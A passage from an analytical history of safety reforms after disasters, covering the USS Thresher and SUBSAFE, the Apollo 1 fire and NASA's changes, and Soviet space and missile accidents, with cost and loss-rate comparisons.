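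Bruce Rule, an acoustics expert who testified to the court, had analysed recordings from the Navy's seabed microphones and thought the court had the order of events wrong. According to a letter in USS Virginia Base's *Information and Security Issues Associated with the Loss of the USS THRESHER*, the disaster began with an electrical failure at 9:11, which stopped the pumps and shut down the reactor. Major flooding at that depth should have produced strong, resonant sounds, and the recordings contained none. Jim Bryant, a retired Navy captain, argues in *55 Years After Thresher Disaster, Navy Still Keeps Secrets on Sub Loss* (2018) that the court did not trust this evidence because it did not fully understand it. In the volunteers' account, smaller leaks and poor trim had already made the boat about 20,000 pounds too heavy, so she would have sunk once she lost power, even without a burst pipe.

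In February 2020, a federal court ruled in a lawsuit that the Navy had to disclose its files, and the Navy released the first batch that September (U.S. Navy, *Department of Navy Releases Records Related to Loss of USS Thresher*, 2020). More than 4,000 pages have followed, but they have not settled the argument. According to The Independent, the Navy said at the time that the documents shed no new light on the cause. The volunteers found that the chart Rule had shown the court was missing. The Navy had instead released one from the same microphones but for the wrong direction.

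Rule's case therefore depends on a recording that outsiders cannot check, and nobody has found the broken pipe that the court's case requires. In both accounts, the reactor stopped and the ballast system could not lift the boat, so the Navy could fix those faults without knowing what came first.

The Navy also handled its uncertainty better than BOAC had after the Elba crash. Both worked through a list of possible causes, but BOAC's Comets returned to full altitude, while the Navy limited every submarine to a depth of 500 feet in the meantime. The court advised keeping the limit until engineers had reassessed each submarine.

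### How SUBSAFE works

The Navy created SUBSAFE in June 1963 and issued its certification rules on 20 December. The programme aims only to keep water out of a submarine and to make sure the boat can recover if water gets in. Other programmes cover fire, weapons and the reactor, which already had its own stricter safety regime.

Engineers first draw a certification boundary around every structure, system and part that matters to those two aims. The boundary includes the hull, the pipes open to the sea and the equipment that blows the ballast tanks. Anyone who designs, buys, makes or tests something inside it has to follow the SUBSAFE rules.

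SUBSAFE also requires proof of compliance, which the Navy calls objective quality evidence: records of the material, the work and the test results, signed by the people responsible. The Navy keeps these records for the life of the boat. Sullivan told Congress that without such evidence there is no basis for certification, no matter how well someone did the work. This reverses the burden of proof that applied in 1962. A missing test record is now a reason to keep a boat in port, whereas the *Thresher* went to sea with thousands of joints that nobody had tested ultrasonically, because nobody had shown that they were bad.

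Any repair to a certified submarine may disturb a sound system, so SUBSAFE controls each re-entry into the boundary. Before the work starts, a document sets out the job and the standard it must meet. The people who authorise, perform and certify the work all sign, and they must restore the system to its certified condition. The *Thresher*'s overhaul shows why these controls are needed. A month before she sank, workers overpressurised one of her tanks and displaced its top by an inch or two. They repaired the tank but did not retest the sea-water system in that part of the boat.

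Three separate groups have to agree before a boat sails: programme managers, who are responsible for cost and schedule; a technical authority, which sets the standards and decides whether to allow exceptions; and a safety and quality office, which runs the audits. Any of them can stop the certification until the others have resolved its objection. Schultz and Nodeen's collection of submariners' memories, *USS Thresher Lest We Forget*, includes an example from Robert Frick, who managed the certification of USS *Seawolf*. The Secretary of the Navy had threatened to fire him if the submarine's commissioning was late. Nearly everyone at the certification meeting said the boat was ready, but when Frick asked the man from the safety office, he said it was not.

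Before a new or overhauled boat goes to sea, the auditors inspect a sample of its equipment and records. They also periodically visit shipyards, contractors and the Navy's own headquarters to check whether people there follow the rules.

Besides changing its paperwork, the Navy gave its submarines valves that the crew could close remotely, better protection for electrical equipment, and an emergency blow system with short, wide pipes. It also approved the use of leftover reactor heat after a shutdown. The emergency blow could itself be dangerous. A crewman of USS *Trigger* recalled that when his boat tested it in September 1964, the boat surfaced with a roll of about 70 degrees and nearly capsized.

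### What the reform cost

Nobody seems to have a reliable total for SUBSAFE's cost. Zeb Alford, who prepared the Navy's presentation to Congress, remembered it as several billion dollars. The officer who supervised the SUBSAFE overhaul of USS *Plunger* in the early 1970s recalled that it took 25 months and cost more than $125 million. In The Day's *Every day, we work to make sure that it does not happen* (2013), Rear Admiral David Duryea could not say what it costs to certify a submarine, because the work continues throughout the boat's life.

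Submarines under construction were delayed. Officials estimated a five-month delay for the Polaris submarines, according to a June 1963 newspaper report that Schultz and Nodeen reprint in part. These submarines carried nuclear missiles and were among the Navy's most urgent projects. Builders cut USS *Flasher*, an attack submarine, in two and added a 13-foot section to make room for more compressed air.

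Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the nuclear propulsion programme, told Congress that building submarines to the proper standard would add only about 2 percent to their cost. He had been pressing for higher standards for years, so he was not a neutral judge. But even if the true figure was several times higher, building them properly would probably have been cheaper than rebuilding a fleet.

The delay did not lose the United States its submarine race with the Soviet Union. According to a history of Rickover's programme on the U.S. Department of Energy's website, a 1967 Pentagon analysis predicted that the Soviet Union would lose about 25 submarines in a war for every American one. Rickover thought this far too optimistic, and in January 1968 a Soviet submarine following an American aircraft carrier turned out to be much faster than expected. But boats of its class had been entering service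 since 1958, so the surprise had nothing to do with SUBSAFE. Unlike de Havilland, whose customers could buy from Boeing while they waited, the Navy was funded by Congress, which approved the money. The Soviet Union was also losing submarines.

### Testing the safety record

The Navy's evidence for SUBSAFE is that submarine losses fell after 1963. It lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, an average of one every three years. Naval Sea Systems Command's *USS Thresher* (2023) reports only one such loss since. That submarine, USS *Scorpion*, was not SUBSAFE certified when it sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard.

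The comparison looks different if the baseline starts at the end of the Second World War. Between then and the start of SUBSAFE, the Navy lost three submarines: USS *Cochino* in 1949, USS *Stickleback* in 1958 and the *Thresher*.

| Period before SUBSAFE | Losses | Average gap | Expected in the next 60 years at that rate | Actual losses, 1963 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1915 to 1963 | 16 | 3 years | 20 | 1 |
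| Late 1945 to 1963 | 3 | about 6 years | about 10 | 1 |

The full baseline implies 20 losses and only one occurred, a difference far too large to be luck. But that baseline includes two world wars, when crews trained in a hurry, and the primitive boats of the 1910s. The comparison shows that American submarines became much safer over a century, and SUBSAFE was only one of the changes in that time.

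The post-war baseline is fairer but provides much weaker evidence. The loss rate had already halved before SUBSAFE existed. If the risk had then stayed constant from 1945 to 2023, the chance that no more than one of the four losses would fall after SUBSAFE began is about 4 percent. Even this figure overstates the evidence for the programme, because the sinking of the *Thresher* in 1963 determined when the "before" period ended. Excluding the *Thresher* raises the chance to about 13 percent. The *Cochino* sank after battery explosions and a fire, and the *Stickleback* after a collision. SUBSAFE was not designed to prevent either kind of accident, although it might help a boat survive one. The post-war figures are therefore consistent with a large benefit but cannot establish one.

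The *Scorpion* complicates the claim further. Sullivan told Congress that it sank for reasons SUBSAFE would not have mitigated, while Naval Sea Systems Command says the reasons are unknown. If they are, nobody can rule out that certification would have saved the submarine. The Navy can truthfully say it has never lost a certified submarine, but it was still sending uncertified ones to sea five years after the *Thresher* sank.

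Floodings that crews survived would be a better test of SUBSAFE than sinkings, because there are more of them. The court listed such accidents on eight submarines before the *Thresher*'s loss. In 2005 the certified USS *San Francisco* hit an undersea mountain and still got home. Duryea and the SUBSAFE director at the shipbuilder Electric Boat both credit the programme, although neither is disinterested. The best argument for SUBSAFE is probably that it requires someone to test the joints that Portsmouth left untested.

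### Decay and repair

By the mid-1980s the SUBSAFE programme had begun to fail. In 1984 the Navy's engineering command ordered a full evaluation, and in September 1985 it set up an independent office for submarine safety and quality. The office's auditors found discrepancies inside the certification boundary, and a series of incidents and breakdowns raised doubts about the quality of SUBSAFE work. The Navy's chief engineer then appointed a group of senior experts to inspect the programme at submarine facilities.

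Sullivan reports that they found complacency "fostered by past success", lax attitudes, and people who were beginning to treat standards as goals instead of firm requirements. Austin had told Congress much the same about the workers who built the *Thresher*. After twenty years without losing a certified boat, people had less reason to believe the rules were necessary.

The independent safety office was part of this repair, so one of SUBSAFE's most important features dates from 1985 and not from the original reform. The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986 added urgency, but the Navy had ordered its evaluation more than a year earlier. The Navy found this decay and began to correct it without losing another submarine.

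The Navy now tries to keep the memory of the disaster fresh through annual training, in which staff watch a video about the *Thresher* and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. Lapses have still occurred. In May 2002 the research submarine USS *Dolphin* flooded and caught fire off San Diego. Her crew abandoned her about two minutes before she would have lost the buoyancy to stay afloat, and everyone survived. Years of modifications had weakened safety features whose purpose people had forgotten. The Navy's reviewers wanted to use the 1963 review of the *Thresher*'s design as a model, but it was not generally available and they had to track down a copy.

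## The Apollo 1 fire of 1967

In May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet Union put the first person into orbit, President John F. Kennedy set the United States the goal of landing a man on the Moon and bringing him home by the end of the decade. Apollo, the NASA programme that took on this goal, therefore had a rival and a public deadline.

On 27 January 1967 a fire in an Apollo spacecraft on its launch pad in Florida killed the three astronauts inside, Virgil "Gus" Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee. They were rehearsing the countdown for the first crewed Apollo flight, due in mid-February. NASA called the mission Apollo 204 at the time, and later reserved the name Apollo 1 for it at the request of the astronauts' widows.

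NASA's schedule left time to spare. It listed a possible landing before the end of 1968, according to *Chariots for Apollo*, a history of the programme's spacecraft.

### Spacecraft 012

North American Aviation was building two versions of the command module, the cone-shaped cabin that carried the crew. Block I could fly only in Earth orbit, while Block II could dock with the lunar lander and travel to the Moon. Grissom's crew had a Block I craft, number 012.

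NASA had been worried about the company for more than a year. In late 1965 General Samuel Phillips, who directed Apollo, took a team to its California factory because delays there were holding up the whole programme. His team reported "little confidence" that the company would meet its commitments, according to *Moonport*, a history of the launch site. Phillips returned in April 1966 and told the company's president that the work was moving in the right direction.

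Spacecraft 012 reached the Kennedy Space Center unfinished that August. NASA's *Report of the Apollo 204 Review Board* counts 113 significant engineering orders outstanding at delivery and another 623 issued afterwards. Nobody knew how many items were open in total. According to Invention & Technology's *Fire In The Cockpit!*, NASA's engineers found nearly 20,000 failures, errors and omissions in the craft. They also had to twice replace its environmental control system, which supplied oxygen and cooling. But in late December the backup crew successfully tested the spacecraft in an altitude chamber and said they were satisfied with it.

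### Pure oxygen at 16.7 pounds per square inch

The January rehearsal was a "plugs-out" test. Engineers would seal the crew inside, run through the countdown, disconnect the ground cables and simulate a launch.

American spacecraft carried a pure oxygen atmosphere because a single gas was simpler to manage than a mixture. In space, the cabin would hold oxygen at 5 pounds per square inch. For the test, engineers raised it to 16.7, 2 pounds above air pressure at sea level. Max Faget, NASA's head of spacecraft engineering in Houston, explained in *Chariots for Apollo* that the extra pressure let engineers check the cabin for leaks.

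It also made the cabin far more flammable. Ordinary air is about 21 percent oxygen, so at sea level oxygen accounts for roughly 3.1 of the 14.7 pounds per square inch of pressure. The test cabin held more than five times as much oxygen as the same volume of ordinary air, and more than three times as much as it would have held in flight.

The cabin also contained many things that could burn, including nylon netting to catch dropped objects, Velcro strips, and materials that were there only for the test. The rules on flammable materials were weak, and none covered where to place them to keep a fire from spreading.

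Shortly before 6:31 p.m., instruments recorded a brief disturbance in the cabin's electrical power. About ten seconds later, the crew reported a fire. Flames ran along the netting and spread across the ceiling, and burning drops of nylon scattered through the cabin. Fifteen seconds after the report, the rising pressure burst the cabin wall, and ten seconds later the air inside was lethal.

The crew could not have got out in that time. The inner hatch opened inwards, so the pressure of the fire held it shut. Even without a fire, removing the hatches took at least 90 seconds. Opening the pressure release valve would have delayed the rupture by less than a second. Five workers outside took turns going into the smoke to remove three layers of hatch. They had either no masks or masks that could not cope with smoke that thick, and the job took about five minutes. The first firefighters arrived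 three or four minutes later.

NASA had considered a quick-opening hatch but rejected it because it might open by accident in space. It had also left out a fire extinguisher, partly because some types gave off poisonous fumes. Both were reasoned choices between risks, but they depended on the designers' belief that they had removed every source of ignition. If they were wrong, the crew had no other protection.

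The assumption was a poor one for a cabin full of wiring. The Teflon insulation resisted fire well but was easy to scrape through, and a circuit breaker could not trip fast enough to prevent a spark from a bare wire. In tests after the accident, such sparks ignited material several inches away.

### Warnings on paper

The danger of oxygen fires was well documented. In 1964 Emanuel Roth, a medical researcher, surveyed the published evidence on spacecraft atmospheres in *Selection of Space Cabin Atmospheres*, a four-part study with one part entirely about fire. He warned that most fabrics, including some supposedly flame-proof ones, would burn violently in pure oxygen, and advised against having them in the cabin. NASA had paid for the study, according to its foreword.

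In the same year, Frank Hendel, a scientist at North American itself, wrote in an article that pure oxygen was a fire hazard even at 5 pounds per square inch, and especially on the launch pad. He added that nobody yet had a way to fight such a fire.

Real fires had also occurred. *Moonport* lists five between 1964 and 1966, at an Air Force base, a Navy diving unit and a factory in California. NASA's (2018) list of past accidents includes one in April 1966 during a test of Apollo's environmental control system. The Soviet Union had lost a trainee cosmonaut in an oxygen fire in 1961 but concealed the accident, so NASA could not learn from it.

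NASA had examined and discarded four methods of putting out a cabin fire, according to a March 1967 press report, *Further Study Of Fire Problem In Spacecraft*. George Mueller, the head of human spaceflight, told Congress after the accident that the agency still had no good way to put one out.

Other warnings are easier to misread in hindsight. Phillips's criticisms concerned management, cost and delay, and NASA told Congress they were unrelated to the fire. The astronauts had asked for 45 changes to the Block I craft, including a new hatch, but they wanted the hatch mainly to make spacewalks easier.

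Thomas Baron, a quality inspector for North American, complained to NASA in December 1966 about poor workmanship, faulty installation and improper testing. The company dismissed him in January. NASA's launch operations chief received Baron's 57-page report on 26 January, the day before the fire.

According to *Moonport*, the company's head of quality control called Baron conscientious and accepted that most of the faults he listed were real, but thought he was too much of a perfectionist for a programme in constant change. An engineer at the launch site joked that heeding every complaint would have delayed the Moon landing until 2069. Baron had not predicted a fire, and he had little documentary proof. But the review board later found many examples of badly installed wiring, one of the faults he had complained about. A manager who received hundreds of his reports had no easy way to tell which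 faults could kill someone.

Roth and Hendel had identified the specific danger, and anyone could have checked it by setting fire to a copy of the cabin. NASA could prepare for a hazard that nobody had encountered, as it did when it quarantined astronauts returning from the Moon, but it did not act on the fire hazard.

### Why nobody called the test hazardous

The Kennedy Space Center took special precautions for hazardous tests, including keeping fire and medical teams on standby. It classified tests as hazardous if they involved fuelled rockets, high-pressure tanks, live explosives or an altitude chamber. The plugs-out test involved none of these hazards, and the criteria did not cover the pure oxygen in the cabin.

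The astronauts had asked to practise an emergency escape at the end of this test because they thought it would be safer than at the next rehearsal, which would use a fuelled rocket and was officially classed as dangerous. Frank Borman, an astronaut who served on the review board, said that none of them "gave any serious consideration to a fire in the spacecraft".

The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences, in *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968), could find no adequate explanation for this. It concluded that a long run of successful tests in pure oxygen had led to "overconfidence and complacency". Both earlier American spacecraft, Mercury and Gemini, had used pure oxygen. Spacecraft 012 had spent more than six hours in oxygen above sea-level pressure in the altitude chamber, about two and a half times as long as it did on the day of the fire. Senior officers had also trusted the pipe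 joints of the *Thresher* because of past success.

The race's role is harder to establish. Nobody knowingly accepted the risk of a fire to save time, since almost nobody thought there was such a risk. But in November 1967 James Webb, NASA's administrator, told the Senate committee that the redesigned capsule included improvements that NASA had known about before the fire but could not have made without a major change to the whole schedule. His example was removing flammable material.

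The review board also found signs of haste. On the evening before the test, NASA issued 209 pages of revisions to the procedure, too late for the staff to learn them. The board did not think this contributed to the fire. More broadly, it judged that people absorbed in the hard problems of space travel had neglected "mundane but equally vital questions of crew safety".

### An investigation without a culprit

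Webb appointed a review board of eight, six of whom worked for NASA. The others came from the Air Force and the Bureau of Mines. An engineer from North American attended for a day or so before the board told him he was not a member. Members of Congress criticised NASA, with reason, for investigating itself, although the Senate committee later found the board objective because it had been so critical of the agency.

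The investigators took the cabin apart piece by piece. They first practised on another command module, and they laid a transparent floor inside the burnt one so they could work without disturbing the evidence. They removed more than 1,000 items and took about 5,000 photographs. Engineers set fire to a full-size mock-up filled with the same materials, and that fire closely matched the real one in timing and pressure.

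The board reported on 5 April, less than ten weeks after the accident. It thought an electrical arc near the environmental control unit was the most probable cause, but the fire had destroyed too much of that area to prove it. As with the *Thresher*, the problems could be fixed without knowing exactly what had started the disaster. NASA had to assume that another spark would occur and make sure it would not kill a crew.

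### What NASA changed

The main changes to the spacecraft and its tests were these.

| Item | Before the fire | After the fire | What the change did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabin materials | Nylon cloth and netting, few limits on amount or position | Glass-based fabrics and Teflon, strict limits | Left a fire with little to burn |
| Hatch | At least 90 seconds to remove, held shut by cabin pressure | One outward-opening hatch, 5 seconds | Let the crew escape even if pressure rose |
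| Cabin gas on the pad | Pure oxygen at 16.7 pounds per square inch | 60 percent oxygen, 40 percent nitrogen | Slowed any fire before launch |
| Pipes | Soldered aluminium | Stainless steel for oxygen, protected joints for coolant | Made leaks less likely |
| Tests in pure oxygen | No special precautions on the pad | Classed as hazardous, with trained rescue staff | Put help close by |

Engineers ran more than 3,000 laboratory tests on more than 500 materials to choose the replacements. The Senate committee considered the new limits on flammable material the most important improvement. Tests on small samples could be misleading, so NASA also kept burning full-size mock-ups.

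NASA continued to use pure oxygen in flight. After launch, the system gradually replaced the nitrogen used on the pad until the crew were breathing oxygen alone at 5 pounds per square inch. Keeping the mixture throughout the flight would have needed equipment that was not yet reliable, and a sudden drop in pressure could have given the astronauts decompression sickness. Changing the gas only on the pad removed most of the danger while largely avoiding these problems, but the choice of materials still mattered in flight.

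Two of the reforms were organisational. NASA set up an Office of Flight Safety, at headquarters and at its field centres, to review design, manufacture, testing and flight. The office was independent of the one that ran the flights, so its safety reviewers no longer answered to the people trying to meet the schedule. Congress added a panel of advisers to look for hazards in NASA's plans.

The other reform was a board to control design changes. George Low, who managed the spacecraft programme after the fire, met its members for several hours every Friday and made every final decision himself. Even a sensible change can damage something nearby or leave the paperwork out of date, and spacecraft 012 had undergone so many hundreds of changes that nobody could say exactly what condition it was in. Low's board required a justification for each proposed change and gave NASA a reliable record of what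 it was about to launch.

### Eighteen months and about 2 percent

According to *Chariots for Apollo*, Mueller told a congressman in March 1969 that the fire had added about $410 million in direct costs, mostly for modifying the spacecraft, and had delayed the first crewed flight by about 18 months. That flight, Apollo 7, took off in October 1968, closer to 20 months after the original date.

The Senate committee's report gives a larger figure, $472 million. NASA raised its estimate of the whole Apollo programme's cost by that amount, from $22.718 billion in 1966 to $23.190 billion in May 1967.

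The $410 million is an estimate, made two years after the fire, of the extra spending that the accident directly caused. The $472 million is the increase in the forecast cost of the entire programme, calculated little more than three months after the fire, before NASA knew how long the redesign would take. Most of that increase came from the longer launch schedule, because thousands of people and several factories cost money every month even when nothing is launched. The figures overlap, so adding them would count some of the cost twice.

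The share is small by either measure. The direct cost was about 1.8 percent of the revised total, and the forecast rose by about 2.1 percent. Both figures are close to Rickover's estimate for building submarines properly. NASA's figures may understate the expense, because North American agreed not to charge for the new hatch, the wiring and other changes that resulted from the fire.

The Moon landing was delayed by less than 18 months. Apollo 11 landed in July 1969, about seven months after the earliest date NASA had thought possible before the fire. Other work had continued while the command module was grounded. The Saturn V rocket made its first test flight in November 1967, and the lunar lander flew without a crew in January 1968. Both had serious problems. In mid-1967 engineers were still worried about the rocket's second stage and about unstable combustion in the engine that would lift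 astronauts off the Moon, so even a perfect command module might have had to wait for the rocket and lander.

Unlike de Havilland, NASA still won its race after stopping for safety. If anyone had opposed an earlier redesign by arguing that it would keep the United States from reaching the Moon first, they would have been wrong.

### Why Apollo could recover

By the time of the fire, North American was well along with the first Block II spacecraft, and most of the new features corrected faults in Block I. According to a list in *The Apollo Spacecraft*, the changes engineers had planned before the fire included a second cooling loop and a rearranged environmental control unit, and those they added afterwards included stainless steel oxygen lines, armoured joints and emergency breathing masks. NASA was therefore modifying the Block II design instead of starting a new one, and it never flew a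 crew in Block I.

The fire also happened on the ground, so investigators had the whole wreck, the recordings and dozens of witnesses within reach. The Comet's investigators, by contrast, had waited months for the Navy to raise pieces from the seabed. If a similar fire had broken out on the way to the Moon, NASA might have had only a few seconds of radio transmission and no cabin to examine.

Finally, Congress kept funding Apollo. The Senate committee recommended that the programme continue, and said that safety should come first even at the expense of the target date. It still defended having a date, arguing that a programme without one would take more and more time and money. Two of its members, Edward Brooke and Charles Percy, went further and wrote that a landing in the 1970s would be no disaster. Congress gave NASA $511 million less than it had requested for the 1968 financial year,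 but only $50 million of the cut came from Apollo.

This support was less secure than it looks now. NASA had not told Congress about Phillips's report. When Senator Walter Mondale asked about it in February 1967, officials said they knew of no such document. He eventually obtained a copy unofficially and accused the agency of deliberately misleading the committee. Legislators who think an experimental programme's managers are lying have a reason to stop funding it, even if they can forgive a technical fault.

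### Did the fire make the landing possible?

Some veterans of Apollo have argued that the United States would not have reached the Moon by 1970 without the fire. If they are right, the fire helped win the race, which strengthens the case for waiting until after a disaster to reform.

In January 1968, the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences reported that the accident had reduced the probability of a landing before 1970. NASA had expected to meet that deadline even before the fire. A June 1966 planning document in NASA's *Exploring the Unknown*, a collection of records from the programme, assumes a landing before 1970 and discusses what to do with any spare rockets. North American's work had also improved during 1966, before the fire.

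These were forecasts, and the people who made the earlier ones had overlooked the danger of fire. Investigators' findings lend some support to the veterans' argument. Before the accident, the Block II design still had soldered oxygen lines, and NASA had not strictly limited flammable material in the cabin or planned to stop filling cabins with high-pressure oxygen on the pad. Spacecraft 012 burned after about nine hours in such conditions, and each later craft would have gone through the same routine. A fire in 1968 or 1969, with less time left and no improved version on the production line, could well have made the deadline impossible to meet. Brooke and Percy worried that without a disaster, important failings in management and quality control might never have come to light.

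To show that a later disaster was likely, a historian would need to identify which of the faults found by the investigation would have remained in Block II, and estimate how often each would have caused a loss. To show that the pause caused little delay, the historian would need the pre-fire schedules for the lander and the Saturn V, with an honest estimate of how late each was going to be. The historian could not establish either claim from people's memories of how much better the programme felt afterwards, because those people also know that the landing succeeded.

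Even strong answers would show only that Apollo needed the reforms, not that the deaths were necessary to bring them about. The board's engineers burned a mock-up of the cabin within ten weeks of the accident and learned how such a fire would spread. Roth's warning had given NASA a reason to run such a test in 1964.

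## Soviet disasters in the same space and submarine races

The Soviet programmes that competed with Apollo and the American submarine fleet also had disasters, and investigated most of them in secret. Historians learned little about the causes until the late 1980s, when censorship eased and Russian archives began to open. *Challenge to Apollo* (Siddiqi, 2000) relies as far as possible on the Russian sources that became available after 1988.

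His history and later accounts make it possible to compare four accidents from the Soviet space and missile programmes.

| Accident | Deaths | Interruption | When the Soviet public learned the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-16 missile explosion, October 1960 | 126 in Siddiqi's account; estimates run from 60 to 165 | Just over two weeks for work on crewed spaceflight | 1989 |
| Fire in a training chamber, March 1961 | 1 | None; a test spacecraft flew two days later | 1986 |
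| Soyuz 1, April 1967 | 1 | 18 months between crewed flights | Parachute failure announced at the time, details in the 1990s |
| Soyuz 11, June 1971 | 3 | Almost 27 months between crewed flights | Loss of pressure announced within two weeks, details still unpublished in 1988 |

### The launch-pad explosion of 1960

The Soviet Union badly needed the R-16, an intercontinental missile, because its first one, the R-7, had disappointed as a weapon. Days before the R-16's first launch, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the United Nations that his country was making strategic rockets "like sausages from a machine", which was untrue of intercontinental missiles.

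On 23 October 1960 the R-16 missile leaked propellant on its pad at Baikonur, the launch site in Kazakhstan. The commission in charge of the launch, chaired by Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the missile forces, ordered repairs without draining the tanks. The next day, half an hour before the planned launch, about 200 people were still near the pad when the second stage fired and ignited the propellant in the first. The control system had no circuit to stop a stray command from reaching the second stage. The fire killed Nedelin, who had scoffed at suggestions that he leave, and Boris Konoplev, whose bureau had designed the control system.

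Mikhail Yangel, the missile's designer, survived because he had gone into a bunker to smoke. Siddiqi writes that Yangel then headed a commission to investigate the explosion. The investigators found the fault, but according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster*, the authorities blamed nobody because they thought the survivors had already suffered enough. The authorities also told the victims' families to keep quiet.

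The government announced that Nedelin had died in an air crash. The CIA had no evidence of any such crash, according to The Space Review, and by December an Italian news service had connected his death with a missile explosion. But RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster* recounts that Soviet readers did not get an account until 1989, when the magazine Ogonyok published one.

The explosion also delayed Vostok, the spacecraft that would carry the first human into orbit, because several organisations worked on both projects. The Soviet leadership had just approved a crewed flight for December. Work resumed after just over two weeks, and planners postponed the flight to late February at the earliest. Yuri Gagarin flew on 12 April 1961, about three weeks before the first American, so the Soviet Union kept its lead despite the pause.

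It is harder to establish what the missile programme changed. Another fatal accident, involving a different missile, happened at Baikonur on 24 October 1963, exactly three years after the first. According to The Space Review, Russia no longer launches from Baikonur on that date. This practice honours the dead, but it does not restrict who can be near a fuelled rocket on other days.

### Soyuz 1

By the spring of 1967 no cosmonaut had flown for two years, while NASA had completed ten crewed Gemini missions and practised docking in orbit. The Soviet Union responded with Soyuz, a new spacecraft that had failed all three of its uncrewed tests. The first could not orient itself for re-entry and blew up, the second exploded on the launch pad, and the third came down in a lake with a hole in its heat shield. In December 1966 the head of the factory had admitted mistakes in assembling several spacecraft.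 According to an internal report quoted by RussianSpaceWeb, no documents could properly trace the installation of some thrusters.

Most of the designers still recommended putting a cosmonaut on the next flight. In The Space Review's *Fifty years later*, Siddiqi reconstructs the decision from archive recordings, diaries and memoirs. He blames pressure to catch up with the Americans, the approach of May Day and the fiftieth anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution, and a management culture that discouraged dissent. At least three senior people objected to the launch but were outvoted. In March, Nikolai Kamanin, the general in charge of cosmonaut training, told Warsaw Radio that haste had killed the Apollo 1 crew and that the Soviet Union was in no such hurry.

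Vladimir Komarov took off the following month. One solar panel failed to open and a sensor fogged up, but he brought the spacecraft back into the atmosphere. The main parachute then stuck in its container. The reserve tangled with the small parachute that should have pulled out the main one, and the capsule hit the ground at about 90 miles an hour.

Komarov's spacecraft had known faults, but he died because of a parachute fault that nobody had predicted, including those who had objected to the flight. The official investigation concluded that when the lid came off the parachute container, the pressure inside dropped to that of the thin outside air, while the cabin around it stayed at sea-level pressure. The difference squeezed the container's walls inwards and trapped the tightly packed parachute.

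The earlier flights could not have revealed this. The first spacecraft blew up before re-entry, the second never left the ground, and the hole in the third let the pressure equalise. At least four drop tests had gone well, which the investigators put down to chance. De Havilland's test of the Comet cabin had also been falsely reassuring, but the cabin had passed, whereas the Soyuz designers knew that all three earlier attempts had failed. One more uncrewed flight might have exposed the jammed parachute without killing anyone. The next Soyuz, which was due to carry three cosmonauts, had the same defect, and Siddiqi thinks they would almost certainly have died too.

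Some participants remembered the warnings differently. Victor Yevsikov, an engineer who worked on the heat shield and later emigrated, recalled four failed test flights, one of which had damaged parachute lines. He also reported a rumour that Vasily Mishin, the head of the design bureau, had refused to approve the flight. *Uncovering Soviet Disasters* (Oberg, 1988) repeats this account, but Siddiqi considers it unlikely that Mishin opposed the launch. In 1990, Mishin complained of constant pressure from above but denied that it had led his deputies into error.

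The commission recommended a larger, conical parachute container with polished walls and an emergency system to cut the small parachute loose. According to RussianSpaceWeb, the commission also called for step-by-step photographs of the parachute's installation, a kind of record that had been missing for the thrusters.

The engineers also suspected that the factory had baked the heat-shield coating without the parachute containers in place, leaving the surfaces inside rough and sticky. Some factory workers angrily denied it, and Mishin believed for years that someone had packed the parachute badly. Polished walls would have helped with a rough surface as well as a squeezed container, so the official repair may have partly addressed a cause that the official report left out.

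The engineers fixed the parachute despite the secrecy, but the secrecy also protected the people who had set the schedule. Dmitri Ustinov, who oversaw the space programme for the Communist Party, had pressed for the flight and then directed the investigation. The parachute bureau's chief designer lost his job in 1968, after two more parachutes failed in tests. NASA had also investigated itself after the Apollo fire, but its managers then had to answer to senators, one of whom obtained a critical report that the managers had not disclosed. The Space Review's account, published fifty years later, places some of the blame on Ustinov and other leaders.

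The Soviet Union launched its next cosmonaut in October 1968, the same month that Apollo 7 flew. It held no public inquiry, but its pause in crewed flights was only a little shorter than NASA's.

### Soyuz 11

In June 1971 Georgi Dobrovolsky, Vladislav Volkov and Viktor Patsayev spent more than three weeks aboard Salyut, the first space station. During their return, explosive bolts separated the sections of their spacecraft and jolted open a valve that should have stayed shut until the capsule was descending under its parachute. The capsule was about 80 miles up. Its air escaped in less than a minute, but closing the valve by hand took several minutes. The three men had no pressure suits and died within two minutes, according to NASA's *50 Years Ago*.

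This accident produced the clearest Soviet counterpart to the Apollo reforms. Engineers redesigned the spacecraft, and no cosmonaut flew again until September 1973. Every Soyuz crew since then has worn pressure suits for launch and landing. The suits protect the crew from any leak, not just one caused by a faulty valve.

On 12 July the investigating commission announced that the cabin had lost its seal but did not say why. Robert Gilruth, the director of NASA's Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston, wrote to ask whether the same thing could happen to Apollo. Boris Petrov, a senior Soviet space scientist, replied that a particular part had failed and that the defect could not concern Apollo, according to Apollo Explorer's *The Partnership*.

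The two countries were by then discussing a joint flight, which took place in 1975. Oberg reports that Soviet engineers told their American colleagues about the leak while preparing for the flight, though the Soviet media had still not published the explanation when he was writing in 1988. NASA's engineers learned about the leak because the joint flight made each side's safety depend on the other's equipment.

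### Would NASA have listened?

The strongest argument that Soviet secrecy killed Americans rests on the death of Valentin Bondarenko, a 24-year-old cosmonaut trainee. On 23 March 1961 he was in an isolation chamber in Moscow, in air that was 50 percent oxygen. He cleaned his skin with cotton wool soaked in alcohol and threw it aside without looking. It landed on a hotplate, and his woollen suit caught fire. The doctor on duty needed several minutes to open the door, and Bondarenko died that afternoon.

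The government supported his widow and son but hid the accident. It is unclear whether his fellow trainees knew about it when Gagarin flew less than three weeks later. Two émigrés published partial accounts in 1982 and 1984, and the newspaper Izvestia confirmed the story in 1986. While the accident remained hidden, rumours spread in the West of a dozen or more cosmonauts lost on secret missions. Oberg checked them in the early 1970s and found no basis for any of the supposed deaths in flight.

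Oberg argues that news of Bondarenko's death might have prevented the Apollo 1 fire. Charles disagrees in *Could the CIA have prevented the Apollo 1 fire?*, where he counts at least seven earlier oxygen-related fires at American test sites, including three in tests of Apollo's own life-support equipment and one that killed two Navy divers. Four days after the Apollo fire, two Air Force technicians died in a pure oxygen chamber, so the fire had not yet changed practice elsewhere in the United States.

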